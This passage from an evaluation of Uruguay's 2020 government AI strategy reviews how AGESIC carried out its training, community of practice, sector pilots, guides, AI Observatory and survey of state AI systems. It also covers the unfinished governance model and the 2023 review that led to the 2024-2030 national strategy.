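This fits the first part of Objective III, a training programme for different disciplines and jobs. The National School of Public Administration helped offer the introductory course. The education ministry and the technological university UTEC helped prepare the general course, so AGESIC also kept its promise to involve academia. Local industry, which AGESIC had also promised to involve, does not appear among the partners.

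The course list gives no enrolment figures and does not name the ministries that took part, so it cannot show whether AGESIC reached its target of training all bodies in the central administration.

Officials who followed AI closely still wanted more training in 2023. At a meeting on 22 August, which *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* summarises, one group asked for courses on AI, ethics and governance by the end of 2024. Another wanted a training plan for the whole state, with its own budget, but expected it to take more than two years to arrive.

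For the general public, the initiative planned awareness campaigns with AGESIC's digital citizenship team and educational organisations. It also published videos in which academics, officials, journalists and people from civil society and industry gave their views on AI.

### The community of practice

AGESIC set up a community of practice for the "knowledge space" promised under Objective IV. By August 2021, more than 70 people had registered, and the community had held two activities with more than 15 government bodies.

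AGESIC's *Reunión #1* (2023), the slides for the community's meeting on 22 June that year, lists more than 75 members and more than 40 public bodies for 2022. Membership had therefore hardly grown, although the community seems to have reached more public bodies. The two counts of public bodies may not be comparable, because the first covers attendance at activities.

The meeting in August 2023 had 23 listed participants, seven of them from the tax authority, DGI. Participants wanted several things that the community might already have provided. One group proposed a shared store of information on AI projects, including each project's technology and lessons learned, so that a body starting a similar project could follow an earlier example. The group suspected that several bodies were unknowingly buying the same platforms. It also thought that some of the regulation it was asking for might already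 exist without officials knowing.

Another group of officials listed "defining the AI ecosystem" as a task for the coming year. This was similar to AGESIC's task under Objective I of mapping the organisations working on AI. If AGESIC had made the map by then, these officials either did not know of it or found it insufficient.

### Pilots in education, health and social policy

Objective VII provided for pilots in strategic sectors but did not name the sectors. fAIr LAC listed four sets of projects in about August 2021:

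- ANEP, the public education authority, was in the final stage of a project to predict disengagement among pupils in lower secondary school.
- Ceibal, the state programme for technology in education, was starting work on an "intelligent content assistant".
- Salud.uy, the digital health programme, was exploring the prediction of cardiovascular disease, appointment scheduling, and diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage.
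- The Ministry of Social Development, MIDES, was exploring possible uses with AGESIC.

ANEP's project was the most advanced and probably the most sensitive. A model of this kind normally learns from the records of earlier pupils to estimate which current pupils are likely to drop out, so that schools can offer help early. But pupils the model misses may get no help, and teachers may expect less of those it wrongly flags.

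fAIr LAC's entry consists of the model's name and stage. This discloses that ANEP was working on it, but does not include the algorithm, training data or tests, which the transparency principle also covers. Test results would be easier to publish than pupils' records and more useful to parents, as they could show how often the model was wrong and for which pupils.

ANEP does not seem to have put the model into regular use by mid-2024. AGESIC's *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial* summarises a survey of public bodies, run from December 2023 to May 2024, in which ANEP reported only one AI case, which was not operating. The summary does not name the case, and the non-operating category includes systems in development or testing as well as discontinued ones. Whether or not the case was this model, ANEP reported no AI system in operation. "Final stage" may have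 meant only that the pilot was nearly over.

Ceibal reported eight cases, more than any other body, and one of them was operating. The content assistant may be one of the eight, but this is unclear. MIDES is not among the bodies that answered.

Some of the strategy's supporters later questioned the choice of sectors. At the expert round table on 30 June 2023, Javier Barreiro, who had promoted the strategy at AGESIC, and Gastón Milano of the software company Genexus suggested prioritizing agriculture. They considered health and education difficult because of the sensitive data involved. Two days earlier, Gabriel Hernández, AGESIC's director of information technology, had told another session that relevant uses were lacking and that some proposed uses of AI made no sense. He wanted simple projects that would save time, according to *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"*. The strategy's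 added value principle required something close to this, and four years after the first draft AGESIC was still looking for good examples.

### Guides

AGESIC's programme for 2023 included three guides, on data management, algorithmic transparency and the proper use of generative AI. The first would serve Objective V and the second Objective VI. The third dealt with a technology that AGESIC had not foreseen in the strategy, since OpenAI released ChatGPT two years after AGESIC finalised the text.

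The agency involved other public bodies in the guide on generative AI from the beginning. For the June meeting, it planned to divide participants into six teams of six to eight people from different bodies and disciplines. Each team would have about 45 minutes to write down what generative AI is, its opportunities and challenges, and recommendations for its use in the state. This was a quick way to learn what officials were worried about, but it would have left most of the technical work to be done afterwards.

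The guide on algorithms became the 2024 recommendations on algorithmic transparency. AGESIC produced them with the access to information unit (UAIP) as part of the observatory.

### The AI Observatory

Under commitment 1.6 of the open government plan, AGESIC and UAIP were to create the observatory. The commitment had four milestones. The middle column below gives the dates that AGESIC presented in June 2023.

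| Milestone | Planned period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hold meetings with interested sectors | May 2022 to June 2024 | Three meetings in 2022, more in 2023 |
| Promote responsible use and publish cases of AI in the state | June 2022 to June 2023 | Survey of cases began in December 2023 |
| Develop criteria for algorithmic transparency | September 2022 to September 2023 | First version in 2024 |
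| Launch the observatory | October 2023 to June 2024 | Reported complete at 30 June 2024 |

The three meetings in 2022 brought together the state, universities, civil society and companies. Participants offered ideas for the observatory at the first, discussed transparency and responsible use at the second, and considered what the guides should contain at the third. AGESIC was due to finish publishing cases in June 2023. That month, it planned to publish them later in the year, along with drafts of two guides, but it missed that date for the cases too. At the end of 2023 the survey had only just begun, so the public still had no official list of the state's AI systems.

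AGESIC's *Observatorio de Inteligencia Artificial* is a website with the reported cases, summaries of the meetings, the transparency recommendations, and links to international frameworks and indices.

Two assessments judged the commitment complete. The first, the Grupo de Trabajo de Gobierno Abierto's *Quinto Plan de Acción Nacional de Gobierno Abierto* (2024), is the country's self-assessment. It put progress at 100%, a level only nine of the plan's 29 commitments reached. The group includes universities and civil society as well as the state, but it relied on progress reports from the bodies responsible, in this case AGESIC and UAIP.

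The second review was independent and came from the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance that reviews its members' plans. The partnership's *Informe de Resultados*, based partly on interviews in April 2025, also found the commitment fully implemented. It rated the early results as moderate, the middle of three levels. The reviewers praised the involvement of civil society and thought the observatory could help citizens monitor the state's use of AI.

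Patricia Díaz of Datysoc, a digital rights organisation that took part, considered the observatory useful and the commitment successful, but said that it "nos dejó gusto a poco" (left us wanting more). Datysoc had stressed police use of AI, which the observatory did not cover. AGESIC said this was because the survey was voluntary and the responsible body had not reported any police use. Díaz accepted that AGESIC's position in government may have prevented it from pressing harder.

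This is a serious gap because the Ministry of the Interior had already bought and tested predictive policing software before the strategy existed. The commitment required AGESIC to publish cases, but not all of them.

### What the survey left out

AGESIC and UAIP sent the survey to 60 bodies, including ministries, state companies, departmental governments, parliament and the courts. Only 22 answered, and 13 of those reported a total of 27 AI cases, eight of which were operating. Three of the eight belonged to the central administration, two at AGESIC and one at the Ministry of Industry, Energy and Mining.

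Machine learning was the most common technology, with 13 cases, followed by language processing with ten. Seven cases used generative AI, and a case could count under more than one technology. A person took part in the final decision in 18 cases, usually with the system's result as one input, and nobody did in the other nine. Some of those nine may have been harmless, since the survey also counted chatbots, but any that decided on people's rights or benefits could fall under the data protection law's rules on automated decisions.

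The real number of systems was probably higher, because only 37% of the bodies responded, leaving out 38, and some answers covered only a small part of an institution. For example, the economy ministry's answer that it had no AI came from its directorate of lotteries, so it is not evidence about the tax authority, which belongs to the same ministry and had sent seven people to the AI community's meeting a few months earlier.

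The survey response from ANTEL, the state telecommunications company, is another reason for doubt. Juan Pablo Pignataro, who ran its data centre, told the June 2023 round table that the company was working with AI on credit assessments of individuals, customer scoring and estimates of demand. In the survey, ANTEL reported one case, which was not operating. Perhaps the other projects were at an early stage, or ANTEL left them out because AGESIC had asked only for cases that had a defined problem and were part of the responding organisation's strategic plan.

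The transparency principle requires disclosure of every process that uses AI, which a voluntary survey cannot achieve. The survey was still a useful start. As reasons why projects stall, public bodies most often mentioned poor or inconsistent data, resistance to change, inadequate infrastructure and tools, a lack of staff, badly specified requirements, and legal questions about confidentiality.

### The missing governance model

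Barreiro told the June 2023 round table that governance was the part of the strategy still pending. *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* also calls governance "un debe", something still owed, in its conclusions. The participants recommended going ahead with individual uses of AI, accompanied by people who could contain any damage, rather than stopping all projects until governance was ready.

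AGESIC's own staff took a similar view. Hernández thought the strategy still needed governance and institutional arrangements, because Objective II promised a governance model but did not specify the roles and rules that ministries would follow. María Eugenia Corti of the Montevideo departmental government wanted a more concise document that would set obligations for public bodies on how to introduce AI.

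By June 2023 AGESIC had a joint programme for data and AI, with a steering committee and a team of specialists. It brought together the agency's technology and information society areas and the units responsible for personal data and access to information. Its first aim for the year was to consolidate the institutional arrangements for data and AI. The programme gave the agency a better way to coordinate its own work, but it did not settle who would approve or audit a ministry's system.

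Two months later, the AI community still listed the main parts of the governance pillar as future work. One group wanted a reference framework within a year, and two groups expected consolidating governance to take up to five years. The strategy had promised a maturity model in 2020. A fourth group proposed one that would certify public bodies and suppliers, and estimated that it would take 13 to 24 months.

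In 2021, AGESIC estimated that it had completed 70% of the strategy. This could still be correct, because Objective II accounts for only a few of the lines of action. But a percentage like this gives a course for managers the same weight as the rules on which most of the principles relied.

### The 2023 review and the change of strategy

By 2023 AGESIC had decided to revise the strategy instead of only finishing it. In March it agreed on technical support from UNESCO and from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay had already adopted UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. The review began with interviews, a comparison with other countries and a diagnosis that drew on both organisations' frameworks. A UNESCO consultant helped apply the organisation's readiness assessment, a method for judging how prepared a country is to use AI ethically.

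The public sessions followed between June and August. Gonzalo Arzúa of the social security institute, BPS, had called the first version a phase of evangelisation. He wanted the next one to set up a structure that could support projects and answer public bodies' questions within a week. Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay asked for a policy that would not depend on each new government's approach.

AGESIC planned to write drafts in September and October, consult the public in November and December, and approve the final version between January and April 2024. A national data strategy was to follow the same timetable.

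AGESIC had not completed either of the two strategies for data and AI that it was due to design by the end of 2023, according to the evaluation *Programa de Apoyo a la Estrategia de Gobierno Digital* (Rocha, 2024). Designing them was a target of a 30 million dollar digital government programme, of which the Inter-American Development Bank was lending 25 million. AGESIC had met 14 of the programme's 19 end-of-2023 targets. The evaluation gave March or April 2024 as the date for public consultation on the strategies and June for their publication.

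AGESIC told the evaluator that it had widened the strategy to the whole country and to private companies, and had to consider recent developments in AI and their ethical implications. These reasons explain why the task was larger than an update, but they explain the missed date less convincingly, because AGESIC already had a national strategy in mind when it drew up its timetable in June 2023. Under that timetable, only drafts would have been ready by December. The missed target was for the new strategies, and Rocha did not evaluate whether AGESIC had carried out the old one.

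Article 74 of Law 20.212 gave AGESIC its wider mandate in November 2023, eight months after the review began. The review produced the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial del Uruguay 2024-2030*, which has ten principles and three areas of work: governance, capacities for AI, and sustainable development. Its governance section starts with institutional arrangements and regulation. The government presents the new strategy as a way for the public sector to sustain and deepen the progress made under the 2020 strategy.
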